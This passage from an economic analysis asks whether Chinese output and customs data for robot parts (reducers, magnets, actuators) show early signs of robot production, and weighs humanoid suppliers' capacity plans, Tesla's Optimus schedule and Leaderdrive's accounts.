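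The next table adds up the reducers needed for all three kinds of robot. It assumes that China had made 3,000 humanoids by April 2025 and 9,000 by September, that humanoid output is spread evenly over 2026, and that quadruped output grows at Denain and Rivière's rate of 130% a year. All quantities are in thousands of reducers.

| Robots | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Jan–Sep 2025 | Jan–Sep 2026 |
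|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 1,542 | 1,938 | 3,695 | 4,770 |
| Humanoids | 66 | 279 | 198 | 627 |
| Quadrupeds | 227 | 522 | 510 | 1,174 |
| Total | 1,835 | 2,739 | 4,403 | 6,571 |
| Growth in total | | 49% | | 49% |
| Official reducer growth | | 73% | | 44% |

By this estimate, legged robots more than explain the gap over nine months but explain only about half of it over the first four. The nine-month match is partly luck, because the estimate assumes that every gear in a legged robot counts as a robot reducer and comes from a Chinese firm in the survey.

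Assuming fewer reducers per industrial robot would give legged robots more weight. With an average of three instead of six, estimated demand grows 66% in January to April, close to the official figure, but it also grows 64% over the nine months, far above the official 44%. No fixed average fits both periods, because demand from legged robots grows steadily in these estimates while the official gap shrinks from 38% to 12%. At least part of the early gap must come from something temporary or from the statistics.

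### Other explanations for the gap

Chinese reducers have been replacing imported ones for years, which raises domestic reducer output even if robot output stays the same. There may be few imported strain wave gears left to replace. Based on the figures in Laifual's prospectus, domestic output would rise by less than 5% if Chinese makers took over all of the main Japanese supplier's sales for robots in China. Chinese makers have more room to gain in RV reducers, where Nabtesco is still the largest supplier worldwide.

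The market share of Chinese robot brands gives a rough idea of how fast Chinese gears could replace imported ones. It rose from 30% of installations in China in 2020 to 57% in 2024, with ten points of that gain in 2024, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. If Chinese brands bought only Chinese gears and foreign brands only imported ones, another ten-point gain, from 57% to 67%, would raise the number of Chinese gears per robot by at most 18%. Import replacement may therefore account for a sizeable part of the gap, but robot makers test gears for a long time before switching suppliers, and a gradual change would not shrink the gap by two-thirds between April and September.

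Selling more robots abroad does not change the number of reducers per robot, because the output figures already include exported robots and their gears. Chinese robot exports rose 45.9% in value in January to March, according to 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室 (2026), a university laboratory that tracks the trade. Caixin's *China’s Robotics Industry Index Rises 6.4%* (2026) reports that exports were growing far faster than production in May. Only exports of reducers sold separately affect the ratio. If those made up 10% of reducer output in early 2025, they would have had to grow sixfold in a year to explain the whole gap.

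A shift towards robots with more joints would have had to be just as abrupt, with the average rising from, say, 4 reducers per robot to 5.5 in a single year, then dropping most of the way back by September. Robot makers do not change their products that quickly in both directions, though collaborative robots and six-joint arms may well be gaining on simpler machines.

Stockpiling fits the timing better. The table gives 1.8 million reducers for January to April 2025. Official growth of 73.3% brings that to 3.2 million for the same months of 2026, about 440,000 more than the robots needed. Robot makers, distributors or the gear makers themselves could easily have stockpiled that many, less than three weeks' supply, if they expected a busy year. Reducer growth would then have fallen below robot growth as they used up the extra stock, which probably happened after April.

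But there is no direct evidence of such stocks. The bureau publishes a ratio of sales to output that would help reveal unsold goods, but only for industry as a whole, and it would miss gears that customers have bought and are storing. 何理, an investment manager quoted by 央广网, advises joint makers to separate sample requests, mass-production forecasts and firm orders before they expand. The official output figure combines gears made for all three.

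New and fast-growing firms could also produce a temporary gap. When a firm passes the 20-million-yuan threshold, the comparable basis should include its past output in the previous year's total, so that not all of its production counts as growth. But a factory that did not exist a year earlier has no past output to include. If such factories made 15% of China's reducers in early 2026, output at the older firms grew 47%, not 73%, and the gap with robots would be 17%.

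The opening of one large plant could move the national growth rate for reducers by many percentage points. At full output, 富临精工's planned factory for 2 million joints a year would supply nearly a quarter of the reducers needed annually for the robots in the table at the 2026 rate. The plant might simply take business from importers or from robot makers' own workshops, in which case reducer output would rise without any more robots being built. After a new plant has been open for a year, its output is also in the previous year's total, so its effect on growth fades, which also fits the shrinking gap.

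Legged robots probably account for much of the gap, and import replacement for some of the rest. Stocks and new plants could explain why the gap was so much wider early in the year. The relative sizes of these effects are guesses. The bureau could settle much of this by publishing the number of reducers produced each month, ideally by gear type.

### Growth rates that do not add up

The robot series, which serves as the benchmark, also has a problem, because its published growth rates are inconsistent. Output rose 29.1% in January to September 2026 and 26.0% in October, yet the bureau put growth for January to October at 32.3%. *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* (王, 2026) quotes the October and ten-month rates from the same briefing. Ten-month growth is a weighted average of the rates for the two periods, so on a single basis it has to lie between 26.0% and 29.1%. With October's usual weight, it should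 have been about 28.8%.

Chinese factories made 595,000 industrial robots from January to September 2025, according to industry ministry figures reported by TechNode (2025). The National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Production Operation in October 2025* (2025) gives 57,858 for October, which would bring the total to about 652,900. But the same release puts the ten-month total at 602,702, about 50,000 lower. The bureau has made large revisions before, so the most likely cause is that it cut the figure for the first nine months by about 8%.

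Smaller changes followed. In the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Production Operation in November 2025* (2025), cumulative growth rose from 28.8% to 29.2% even though November's own growth was only 20.6%, the same oddity as in October 2026. The full-year total was then about 9,200 robots higher than the sum of the published figures for January to November and for December. In April 2026 the bureau removed about 7,800 robots from the first quarter.

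Another large autumn revision would fit the 2026 figures. Growth of 32.3% on the 602,702 robots made in January to October 2025 gives a ten-month total of about 797,000 for 2026, barely more than the 795,000 already reported for the first nine months. October should have added about 73,000, so the bureau would have had to remove about 70,000 robots, or 9%, from the earlier months, much like the year before. A published ten-month total near 797,000 would support this explanation, and one near 868,000 would rule it out. The comparable base may differ from 602,702, however, so a total in between would prove little.

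The bureau does not explain why it makes such revisions. It says in its notes that some company groups report the same output in more than one region, and that it removes these duplicates after special surveys. That could account for an annual cut, but the bureau does not link it to robots.

Growth for January to September would have to be about 33%, not 29.1%, to bring the ten-month rate to 32.3%. The nine-month gap would then shrink from 12% to 9% against the unrevised reducer figure, though the bureau may well have revised the reducers too. In October 2025 the bureau removed 8% from its figure for nine months of robot output, which is more than the 7% signal that a three-month lead would produce even if output of factory arms accelerated sharply.

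## What customs records show about robot parts

Customs records give quantities, values and partner countries, while the growth rates that China quotes for reducer output include none of these. The exporting and importing countries also record each shipment separately, so one record can be checked against the other. The records' weakness is that governments designed the product codes for charging duties rather than for counting robot parts.

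### From a shipment to a monthly figure

When a Japanese gear maker sends 1,000 strain wave gears to Shanghai, it files a declaration in Japan listing the product code, quantity, value and destination. The importer files another when the gears clear customs in China. Each country totals its declarations monthly. According to CME Group (2025), China's statistics have followed the international rules for merchandise trade since 1980 and cover only the mainland, so trade with Hong Kong and Taiwan counts as foreign trade.

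Japan's export records and China's import records for the same gears seldom match exactly. The Chinese value includes freight and insurance, and the Japanese value does not. Gears that leave Japan on 28 March and arrive in April count as March exports for Japan and April imports for China. If the gears pass through a warehouse in Hong Kong, Japan may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Japan, because importers report the country of origin.

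Chinese robot exports to the United States show how much a month at sea can matter. They were worth $24.9 million in January to March 2026, according to the digital economy laboratory at Beijing's University of International Business and Economics (UIBE). They grew 66% in the next quarter, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Global Industrial Robot Trade* (2026), which would bring them to about $41 million. On the American side, China supplied 6% of robot imports worth $551 million, or about $33 million. Growth of 66% a quarter is about 18% a month. If the goods took a month to arrive, the American figure should be about $35 million, which is close. (The sources may not use identical codes, so the match could be partly luck.)

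Chinese customs published its totals for October 2026 on 10 November, but figures for a single product and country take longer. The August figures for magnet exports came out on 20 September. The statistics bureau released October's robot output on 16 November, as 王 reported. Detailed trade figures therefore come out no earlier than figures for Chinese robot output, so an imported part can give early warning only if it arrives well before the robot is built.

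### What the codes cover

Most countries use the same first six digits, which come from an international list called the Harmonized System.

| Code | Coverage | Robot items | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8483.40 | Gears, gearboxes, ball and roller screws | All types of reducer, and screws | Gearboxes for conveyors, ships and wind turbines |
| 8501 | Electric motors and generators | Servo motors and many actuators | Motors for pumps, fans and appliances |
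| 8505.11 | Permanent magnets made of metal | Magnets for servo motors | Magnets for cars, wind turbines and loudspeakers |
| 8537.10 | Control panels and numerical controls up to 1,000 volts | Robot controllers sold separately | Switchboards and controls for other machines |
| 8428.70 | Industrial robots for lifting and handling | Complete robots | |
| 8479.50 | Industrial robots not listed elsewhere | Complete robots | |

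Countries can add digits to the six-digit international customs codes, but the lines for gearboxes, magnets and motors in China's eight-digit tariff don't isolate robot parts. Planetary reducers and rare-earth magnets have separate lines, but planetary reducers also go into wind turbines and construction machines. Strain wave gears share a catch-all line with other gearboxes. The tariff sorts motors mainly by type of current and power, so a servo motor can share a line with a pump motor of the same size.

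Japan's nine-digit codes divide the goods differently from China's, so a comparison of Japanese and Chinese records has to use the six digits they share. At that level, a strain wave gear is in the same category as a ship's gearbox.

### China's trade in finished robots

Finished robots are easier to track than their parts. UIBE's laboratory compiles a monthly series from nine Chinese tariff lines. One covers handling robots, and three are subdivisions of 8479.50: collaborative robots, other multi-purpose robots and a remainder. The other five cover robots for painting, resistance welding, arc welding, laser welding and moving wafers in chip factories. The two international robot codes alone would have captured 80% of exports and 73% of imports by value in early 2026.

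The figures below come from UIBE's reports, except those for 2023, which follow from the growth rates for 2024.

| Period | Exports ($ million) | Change on year | Imports ($ million) | Change on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Nov 2023 | 714 | | 1,915 | |
| Jan–Nov 2024 | 992.8 | +39.1% | 1,128.1 | −41.1% |
| Jan–Nov 2025 | 1,500.4 | +51.3% | 1,252.8 | +11.1% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 451.7 | +45.9% | 353.5 | +8.3% |

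China's robot exports grew unevenly in the first quarter of 2026, rising about 75% in January and February but only 9.7% in March. Brazil and Spain, which had bought very few Chinese robots a year earlier, accounted for 45% of the quarter's increase, and arc-welding and painting robots accounted for 37%. These shipments look like equipment for a few new car plants, though the records do not identify the buyers.

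Growth stayed low after March. Industrial robot exports reached nearly 10 billion yuan in January to September, up 16.9%, according to 新华网's *韧性彰显 2026年前三季度外贸量质齐升* (2026). ICT Business' *China Robot Exports Rise to $1.7 Billion* gives 3.2 billion yuan for the first quarter, close to UIBE's figure. If all these figures cover the same codes, exports in April to September were only about 7% higher than a year earlier. Growth in Chinese robot output also slowed in the spring, so exports did not signal that slowdown in advance. China's share of world robot exports still rose from 9% in early 2024 to a record 18% in April to June, compared with Japan's 21%, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator.

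Imports rose modestly overall, with imports of multi-purpose robots up 36.9% in January to March 2026 and imports of wafer-handling robots down 25.0%. Chinese chip makers may have bought fewer wafer-handling robots or switched to domestic ones. Output figures for these robots would be needed to tell which, but China's statistics bureau publishes only a total for industrial robots.

The choice of customs codes also changes the measured trade balance. On UIBE's nine codes, China had a robot trade surplus of $248 million in January to November 2025. The Chinese commerce ministry's *出口商品技术指南* (2026), a guide for robot exporters, adds surgical robots and gives a surplus of $60 million for the full year. Expensive imported surgical robots probably explain most of the difference.

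### When a new code looks like a boom

Shenzhen's exports of "separately listed" robots rose more than 13-fold in January to October 2026, to 15.15 billion yuan, according to 每经网's *前10月，深圳机器人出海同比增13.1倍* (2026). But China had introduced three new customs codes for robots on 1 January, two for cleaning robots and one for "intelligent bionic robots", so robots previously exported under broader codes appeared in the robot total for the first time.

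This probably explains most of the jump. Exports from Guangdong, which includes Shenzhen, fell 0.2% in the first quarter on UIBE's nine older lines. Nationally, cleaning robots made up 14 billion of the 19.99 billion yuan of robots that China exported in January to May, according to Gasgoo's *China's Robot Exports Reach Nearly 20 Billion Yuan*. Their share was even larger by units, with only about 70,000 industrial robots among the 10.4 million exported in those months, according to Global Times' *China's robot exports near 20 billion yuan in Jan-May* (2026).

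The bionic line is the most promising of the new ones, because it probably includes humanoids and robot dogs. Gasgoo reported that exports under it had passed 8,000 units by May, and TechNode's *China’s electric vehicle exports rise 68.7% in H1 2026* (2026) reported that they had passed 10,000 by June. If the line covers only humanoids, China exported more than half of the roughly 19,000 it made in the first half of 2026, but the share was probably closer to an eighth if robot dogs are also included. Year-on-year growth rates will be available from early 2027.

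Trade rules may distort this series before then. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen et al., 2026) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission decided on 28 July 2026 to stop authorising new foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds for sale. Previously approved models are exempt, so Chinese exports to the United States could hold up for a while and then drop as those models age, regardless of demand.

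### Following Japanese reducers into China

Falling imports of a part can mean that factories need fewer of them or that domestic makers have taken over the business. Output figures help to separate these explanations because, leaving aside changes in stocks,

domestic use = output + imports − exports

Import figures alone don't show whether a country's factories are using more or fewer reducers. If a country makes 700,000 reducers, imports 300,000 and exports none, its factories use a million. If imports fall to 200,000 the next year, use could have risen 30%, with domestic output growing to 1.1 million and replacing some imports, or fallen 30%, with output dropping to 500,000.

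China's robot imports in 2024 are an example of replacement. They fell 41% in January to November, although IFR counted about 7% more robot installations in China that year. Foreign brands' share of those installations fell from 53% to 43%, so they sold about 13% fewer robots there. The larger fall in imports suggests that foreign makers also supplied more of their Chinese customers from plants in China, cut their prices or ran down stocks.

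China's imports then recovered somewhat in 2025, and Japan more than accounted for the increase. Purchases from Japan rose 30.9% in January to November, to $843 million, according to UIBE. Purchases from all other countries combined fell about 15%, although a few, such as Malaysia, sold more. Japanese records also show that JARA members' exports to China rose in 2025.

Chinese robot output was growing in 2025, and Chinese reducer output probably was too. The 35% fall in reducer orders at Harmonic Drive Systems' Chinese segment therefore suggests that buyers were switching to Chinese reducers, and perhaps also using up some of their stocks.

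Even complete customs figures for code 8483.40 would not clearly show a fall in imports of robot gears. The Laifual prospectus puts Harmonic Drive Systems' sales of these gears in China at 115 million yuan in 2025, or about $16 million. If China's imports from Japan under the whole code were worth $500 million (an assumed figure), a 35% fall in those gears would lower the total by about 1%. A few large gearboxes for other machines could easily hide that change. The customs value of the gears may be even lower than the sales figure, because the Tokyo company sells to its own Shanghai subsidiary and declares an internal price.

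Comparing the two countries' records would catch some errors. China's import figure should exceed Japan's export figure by a fairly steady margin because it includes freight and insurance. If the margin suddenly widened, the likely cause would be a change in customs code or shipping route. A steady margin would confirm that gearboxes of some kind were shipped, but it would not show how many were for robots.

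Most of the Japanese reducers that reach China may arrive inside robots. At about $20,000 each, roughly JARA's average export price excluding mounters, $843 million of robots is about 42,000 machines. With four to six reducers per robot, they contain between 170,000 and 250,000 reducers. The Tokyo supplier sold only 60,000 loose reducers for robots in China that year. Other Japanese makers, above all Nabtesco, also sell loose reducers there, so the actual gap is smaller. If buyers switched from Chinese robots with Japanese reducers to complete Japanese robots, the recorded reducer trade would fall even though the same reducers kept arriving.

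### Magnets under export licences

The magnet series shows how much a government can change trade in a part even when demand stays the same. Most servo motors have rare-earth magnets in their rotors, and makers often add dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep their strength when hot. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including these two, and for magnets containing them. Applicants had to explain what the magnets were for and who would use them, and approvals were slow at first.

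China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May 2025, 74% less than a year earlier, because Chinese officials had held up shipments. After officials released them, exports rose fivefold to about 6,150 tonnes in August. That is a doubling time of about 1.3 months, far faster than any robot series. Anyone using magnet exports to measure motor production would have mistaken the delay and release of shipments for a collapse and then a surge in production.

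In April 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the delay had affected production of the Optimus humanoid robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. When a robot maker cannot get magnets, magnet imports fall before its output does. The import series is therefore useful for spotting shortages early, even when it is no use for measuring demand.

In October 2025 China announced wider controls, which would have covered five more rare earths and some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. It suspended them in November after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, but left the April licences in place. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. As of early December, customs had not published its November figures, so the trade data cannot yet show any effect of the deadline.

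October's figures would be hard to interpret as well, because customers who expected the controls to return had a reason to stock up. The value of rare-earth exports rose 45% that month, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026), but higher prices could also explain the increase. That series covers rare-earth materials rather than finished magnets. ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026) reported that the export volume of these materials fell 8.7% in January to October. Magnet exports had reached a record in the first half of the year, so using rare earths as a proxy for magnets would have shown a fall instead of a rise.

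Export figures by country help to distinguish the effects of policy from those of demand. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, magnets flowed freely to most countries while China held back shipments to the United States and, from January, restricted those to Japan. A worldwide drop in demand for motors would reduce shipments to most countries, not only to two whose governments were in dispute with Beijing.

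August fits the same pattern. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reported that magnet shipments to the United States fell to 512 tonnes shortly before another summit, 13% below the year before and 20% below July. Shipments to Japan were 17.1% lower than a year earlier, after a 52.2% drop in July, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Exports of tungsten to Japan fell 94.7% and flake graphite 36.5%. Servo motors need little or no tungsten or graphite, so a fall in motor production would not explain why all three dropped together.

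The trade figures do not show that the magnet restrictions contributed to the gap between Japanese robot orders and robot production in the summer of 2026. Fanuc reported supply bottlenecks, but Japan makes magnets itself.

Even without export controls, humanoids would barely show up in this series. Assuming each contained 3 kilograms of magnets, the 16,000 made in 2025 needed 48 tonnes, less than a tenth of what China sent to the United States in August 2026 alone.

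### Parts that never appear at the border

China makes most of its robot parts and installs them in robots domestically, so customs has no record of them. Most of the finished robots stay in China too. In early 2026, China made about 90,000 industrial robots a month and exported about 14,000. If the parts were made in China and the robots were sold to Chinese factories, production could double several times without affecting any trade series.

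Even parts that cross a border may not be recorded separately if they are inside a larger product. The Harmonized System classifies a motor with a gearbox attached as a motor, so customs counts a humanoid's actuator under 8501 and does not record the reducer inside it under 8483.40. If a humanoid maker switched from importing motors and gears separately to importing complete actuators, gear imports would fall and motor imports would rise in value, even with no change in the number of joints. If it imported whole robots instead, both gear and motor imports would fall.

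Customs data should be a better indicator for a country that makes few robot parts itself. Bethel and colleagues, American robotics researchers, report that nobody in the United States currently produces the actuators for humanoid robots or winds their motors. Companies that design components there typically have to manufacture them abroad. American producers do not supply some basic motor parts even in the small quantities a laboratory needs. Bethel and colleagues also list sensors, wiring, batteries and cameras as often coming from overseas.

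The paper argues for more federal research funding and gives no import volumes or shares for motors, so it is better evidence that the dependence exists than of how large it is. It also warns that foreign suppliers buy parts from other countries. An American company could therefore switch from a Chinese motor to a Vietnamese one and still depend on Chinese magnets, even though the customs record would show only Vietnam.

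If American humanoid makers import nearly all their actuators, an increase in production would appear first in actuator imports, weeks or months before the robots were finished. Customs records currently don't distinguish these actuators from imported motors for pumps, fans and appliances. A separate tariff line for robot actuators, like the one China now has for bionic robots, would let analysts track them, but calculating a growth rate would take a year of data.

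## Humanoid robot suppliers that built capacity before orders

Humanoids barely show up in customs records or national output figures, so the next place to look for early signs of a buildout is their suppliers' plans and accounts. Goldman Sachs analysts visited nine Chinese suppliers from 3 to 6 November 2025. According to wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs surveyed Sanhua and other 'Chinese robotics supply chains'*, most were planning plants in China, Thailand or Mexico with capacity for 100,000 to 1 million "robot equivalents" a year, meaning enough of the supplier's part for that many robots. None confirmed a large order or a clear production date.

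Adding up the nine plans would overstate how many robots the parts could build. RobotToday's *What Goldman Sachs Discovered About China's Humanoid Robots* lists companies that make different parts, including actuators, gears, hands and outer structures, and a million sets of actuators and a million pairs of hands make only one million robots. Sanhua and Tuopu both make actuators, though, so they partly compete to supply the same robots.

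Goldman's own forecast was for 1.38 million humanoid shipments worldwide in 2035, so a single supplier with capacity for a million robots could serve 72% of the world market ten years later. Denain and Rivière estimate 16,000 humanoids for 2025. Reaching Goldman's figure from there would take steady growth of 56% a year, with shipments close to 100,000 in 2029 and above a million only in 2035. If output instead kept doubling every six months, it would pass 100,000 in 2027 and a million in 2028. The largest plans were about seven years too early if growth is steady, and roughly on time if the doubling continues.

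### Why build before the order

A supplier usually needs a production line before it can win a large order. Tesla staff, for example, inspect a supplier's line for quality and compliance before letting it start production, an industry source told The Paper (2026), a Shanghai news outlet.

The possible profit is also large compared with the cost of a first step. RobotToday reports that Tuopu planned to spend 7 to 8 billion yuan on a site in Thailand with capacity for up to a million humanoids a year. A broker's report summarised in 中财网's *拓普集团机器人产能加速落地 液冷订单破17亿驱动新增长* (2026) values the actuators in one robot at tens of thousands of yuan. If they sell for 30,000 yuan per robot and earn a 10% profit before the cost of the plant, a plant running at full capacity would earn 3 billion yuan a year, or 15 billion over five years.

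If Tuopu spent 7.5 billion yuan at once, and the plant was worthless without the order, the chance of winning the order would have to exceed 50% for the investment to pay off. But it could spend 750 million yuan on the first tenth and build the rest only after the order arrived. Winning the order would then bring 8.25 billion yuan after the remaining construction costs, so the first step would pay off at any chance above 9%. The suppliers told Goldman they would expand gradually as orders came in. Most of them also make car parts and may be able to reuse some of the equipment, which would lower the required chance further.

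A supplier can therefore plan for a million robots while believing the order will probably never come. If several suppliers compete for one customer, building capacity can be a reasonable bet for each of them even if most of that capacity ends up idle.

### From plans to deliveries

"Capacity" and "mass production" can describe very different stages, and the companies often leave the quantities out.

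| Stage | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | A plan, perhaps a site | Tuopu's Thai project for up to a million robots a year |
| Installed capacity | Equipment ready to run | Tuopu's actuator base in August 2026 |
| Samples | Parts for a customer to test | Most humanoid parts that the nine suppliers shipped in late 2025 |
| Small batches | Parts for pilot production | Tuopu's actuators in 2026 |
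| Volume supply | Large, repeated deliveries | Leaderdrive's 425,000 strain wave gears in 2025, mostly for other robots |

Tuopu's actuator base was ready for production by August 2026, but its robot business brought in only 14.05 million yuan in the first half of the year, according to 中财网's *拓普集团机器人液冷双轮驱动 盈利环比大增35.8%* (2026). That was 83.4% more than a year earlier, but only 0.1% of the 14.2 billion yuan total revenue in its half-year filing. If the actuators for one humanoid sell for 30,000 yuan, that robot revenue would cover about 470 humanoids. A broker cited in 中财网's *拓普集团Q3利润承压但人形机器人执行器将放量* (2026) expects deliveries in larger batches only from 2027.

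Sanhua is harder to judge. In August 2026, it told investors that its main robot actuators were in batch delivery and that it was ramping up its lines, but gave no volumes. 中财网 mentions a goal of a million units by 2030 but does not make clear whether the units are robots or actuators. McKinsey counts 28 body actuators in Tesla's Optimus, so a million actuators would be enough for only about 36,000 such robots.

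Roller screws are at an earlier stage. Leaderdrive was still buying equipment and testing its process in 2026, and 80% of the screws it machined were good, according to 中财网. *TBI Motion taps humanoid robot demand with small-batch shipments* (Liao, 2026) reports that TBI Motion, a Taiwanese maker of screws and linear guides, had begun shipping humanoid parts in small batches by June.

Sensor sales are hard to track. Goldman found that suppliers that began with actuators had added sensors to their product ranges, and a company that sells sensors inside complete joints may never report those sales separately. Bearings can pose a similar problem. Gasgoo's *Zhenhua Bearing's Robot Joint Bearings Enter Volume Supply* (2026) gives the Shanghai bearing maker's total output, 84 million sets a year, but not how many are for robots.

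Quanzhibo, a joint maker in Wuxi that was not among the nine, offers better evidence. Its automated line opened in April 2026 and finishes a joint every 90 seconds, according to Securities Times's *人形机器人商业化提速 国产精密减速器需跨过一致性门槛* (2026). Its customer Leju has a line that can finish a humanoid every 30 minutes, or more than 10,000 a year. In that time Quanzhibo can make 20 joints, about enough for one robot, so its capacity roughly matches that of an existing robot line. But both figures are maximum speeds, and neither shows how many hours the line runs.

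### Tesla's changing schedule

Many of these suppliers were waiting for Tesla. Goldman's report treated the launch of the third Optimus, then expected in February or March 2026, as a test of whether orders would follow. Yicai's *事关特斯拉机器人业务，多家供应链企业回应* (2026) reports that Tesla had shelved a target of 5,000 robots for 2025 and, by April 2026, expected to show the new model around midyear and start production in July or August.

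In September 2026, Chinese media reported that Tesla staff were inspecting suppliers around Ningbo and had placed orders for mass production. When Yicai phoned three suppliers, Tuopu's representative said they had received no notice of an inspection, though Tesla engineers regularly worked at its plant and the two companies were developing actuators together. Sanhua's representative did not know about a new round of inspections, and Joyson, an electronics supplier, would not discuss customers. Three days later, a source told The Paper that Tesla had inspected all three and that each already had orders, some larger than others, but gave no quantities.

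The reported production plans were just as inconsistent. IT之家 (2026), a technology site, put the plan for 2026 at about 50,000 robots, while The Paper mentioned several thousand. An analyst who used the higher figure to forecast parts demand could have overestimated it by a factor of ten.

Tesla announced on 21 October that production of its Optimus robot had begun in Fremont, California. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) quotes the company as calling these its first production-quality robots. Most of a line designed for a million robots a year was in place. But *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said it would take at least another year to reach the planned 20,000 a week, and that deliveries to other companies would begin around the end of 2027. Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for Optimus, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*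 (易, 2026).

Even a finished assembly line is weak evidence of how many robots Tesla can make. Musk said output would depend on the weakest of about 10,000 parts. If Optimus has 14 strain wave gears, as calypsoresearch estimates, a million robots would need 14 million, more than Denain and Rivière think the world makes in a year. The design is also still changing. A Tesla engineer named the hands and some custom gears as remaining problems, so a supplier that had installed machines for the current gear might have to refit them.

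Tesla plans to start by building 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks and collect training data in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At 14 strain wave gears each, they would need 140,000 to 280,000 gears, between a third and two-thirds of what Leaderdrive sold in 2025. Such an order would be real and the gears would go into finished robots, but it would show only that Tesla was willing to pay for training data, not whether factories wanted to buy humanoids.

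### What Leaderdrive's accounts show

Unlike Tuopu, Leaderdrive sells robot parts in large numbers. It reported a 56.1% rise in third-quarter revenue and a 30% rise in profit for the first nine months of 2026. But its operations used 71.3 million yuan of cash in those nine months, after generating about 110 million a year earlier. Unpaid invoices or unsold gears can cause this, so the balance sheet is worth checking.

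The figures below are in millions of yuan and come from 绿的谐波, except fourth-quarter sales, which also use the 2025 total that 中财网 reports.

| | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the latest quarter | 164 | 242 | +47% |
| Inventories | 285 | 427 | +50% |
| Owed by customers | 194 | 302 | +55% |
| Owed to suppliers | 112 | 299 | +166% |
| Construction in progress | 184 | 326 | +77% |
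| Paid in advance by customers | 3.3 | 6.7 | +105% |

Leaderdrive's inventories and the amount customers owed it grew only slightly faster than its quarterly sales. Customers owed about 114 days of sales at the end of September, up from 109 days at the end of 2025. There is little sign that Leaderdrive was pushing gears onto customers who could not pay.

Leaderdrive explains the negative cash flow differently. Some customers pay with bank bills, which are promises by a bank to pay later. The company used many of these bills to pay for new equipment, so the money never appeared as cash from operations. It also paid suppliers with its own bills, which used up cash when they came due.

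The accounts roughly support this. Subtracting the increases in inventories and customer debts from Leaderdrive's nine-month profit of 122 million yuan, then adding the increase in what it owed suppliers, including unpaid bills, gives a cash inflow of about 96 million yuan. That is 167 million more than the company reported. Its plant and unfinished construction grew by 177 million yuan over the same period. The calculation leaves out depreciation and some smaller items, but it suggests that the missing cash went mainly into factories.

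Inventories still matter for anyone using parts output as an indicator. The 142 million yuan increase in Leaderdrive's inventories equals about 35% of its cost of goods sold over the nine months, assuming the first half's gross margin of 32%. The quarterly accounts do not separate steel, unfinished gears and finished gears. If much of the increase was finished gears, China's official reducer output would already include them even though they had not reached a robot maker.

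Most of the gears Leaderdrive sells probably go into machines other than humanoids. It had 27.5% of the Chinese market for strain wave gears in robots in 2025, according to 中财网, or about 385,000 gears. Gears for humanoids made up 11% of that market. If Leaderdrive had the same share of those, it sold about 42,000 of them, a tenth of its total.

虎嗅's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026) reports that Leaderdrive supplied up to about 70% of the strain wave gears for the upper limbs of robots from Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers. But Unitree shipped only a little over 5,000 humanoids in 2025. calypsoresearch estimates that Unitree's cheap models use five gears each. At that rate, 70% of the gears would be about 18,000. Unitree also develops its own joints and reducers. If it began making these gears itself, Leaderdrive's orders could fall while Unitree's robot output rose.

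Leaderdrive is investing cautiously despite its sales growth. In late 2024 it raised money for a plant that would add a million strain wave gears a year, but in 2026 it postponed completion from the end of that year to the end of 2028. According to 虎嗅, the company is giving more priority to lines that can switch quickly between gear models while humanoid designs keep changing. It also used only 68% of its capacity in 2025, when it sold 425,000 gears. That implies room for about 200,000 more, enough for 10,000 humanoids with 20 gears each.

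Leaderdrive's rival Laifual was busier, using 95.1% of its capacity in the first half of 2026. It shipped 239,500 gears, 112% more than a year earlier, and its cost per gear fell 27%. A buyer who could not get gears from Laifual might well have found them at Leaderdrive. Leaderdrive's customers had paid only 6.7 million yuan in advance, equal to two and a half days of sales. They would probably have paid much more if they had feared a shortage.

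The accounts are therefore good evidence that customers received gears and were billed for them. They cannot show whether those customers built robots with the gears, or whether the robots did useful work. Data on the robot makers' own stocks of parts would help show this, and so would orders for replacement gears, because a gear wears out mainly when the robot moves.

### How many humanoids were there?

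Research firms also disagree about the number of finished humanoids. For 2025, Omdia counted just over 13,000 worldwide (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). Denain and Rivière estimate 16,000. GGII's figure, cited by Securities Times, is about 18,000 in China alone. Forecasts for 2026 differ even more, from Morgan Stanley's 28,000 in China to GGII's 62,500.

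Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 272% from a year earlier, as TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports. That growth corresponds to a doubling time of 6.3 months, very close to Denain and Rivière's estimate. It also puts the first half of 2025 at about 5,100 robots. Combining this with two of the annual totals for 2025 gives opposite answers about acceleration:

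| Total for 2025 | Shipments in the second half of 2025 | Growth on the previous half-year | Growth in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7,900 | 53% | 143% |
| 18,000 | 12,900 | 151% | 48% |

Growth sped up sharply in 2026 if we use the lower total, but slowed down if we use the higher one. Neither row is a proper series, since each combines figures from different firms, but a difference of 5,000 robots is enough to hide the change that an early indicator is supposed to detect.

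Some of the difference comes from what the firms count. Several Chinese makers sell robots with a human-like upper body on wheels, which one firm may include and another may leave out. A robot that its maker keeps for training has been produced but not sold, and may or may not have been shipped. GGII's figure for 2025 was also a projection and covered only China.

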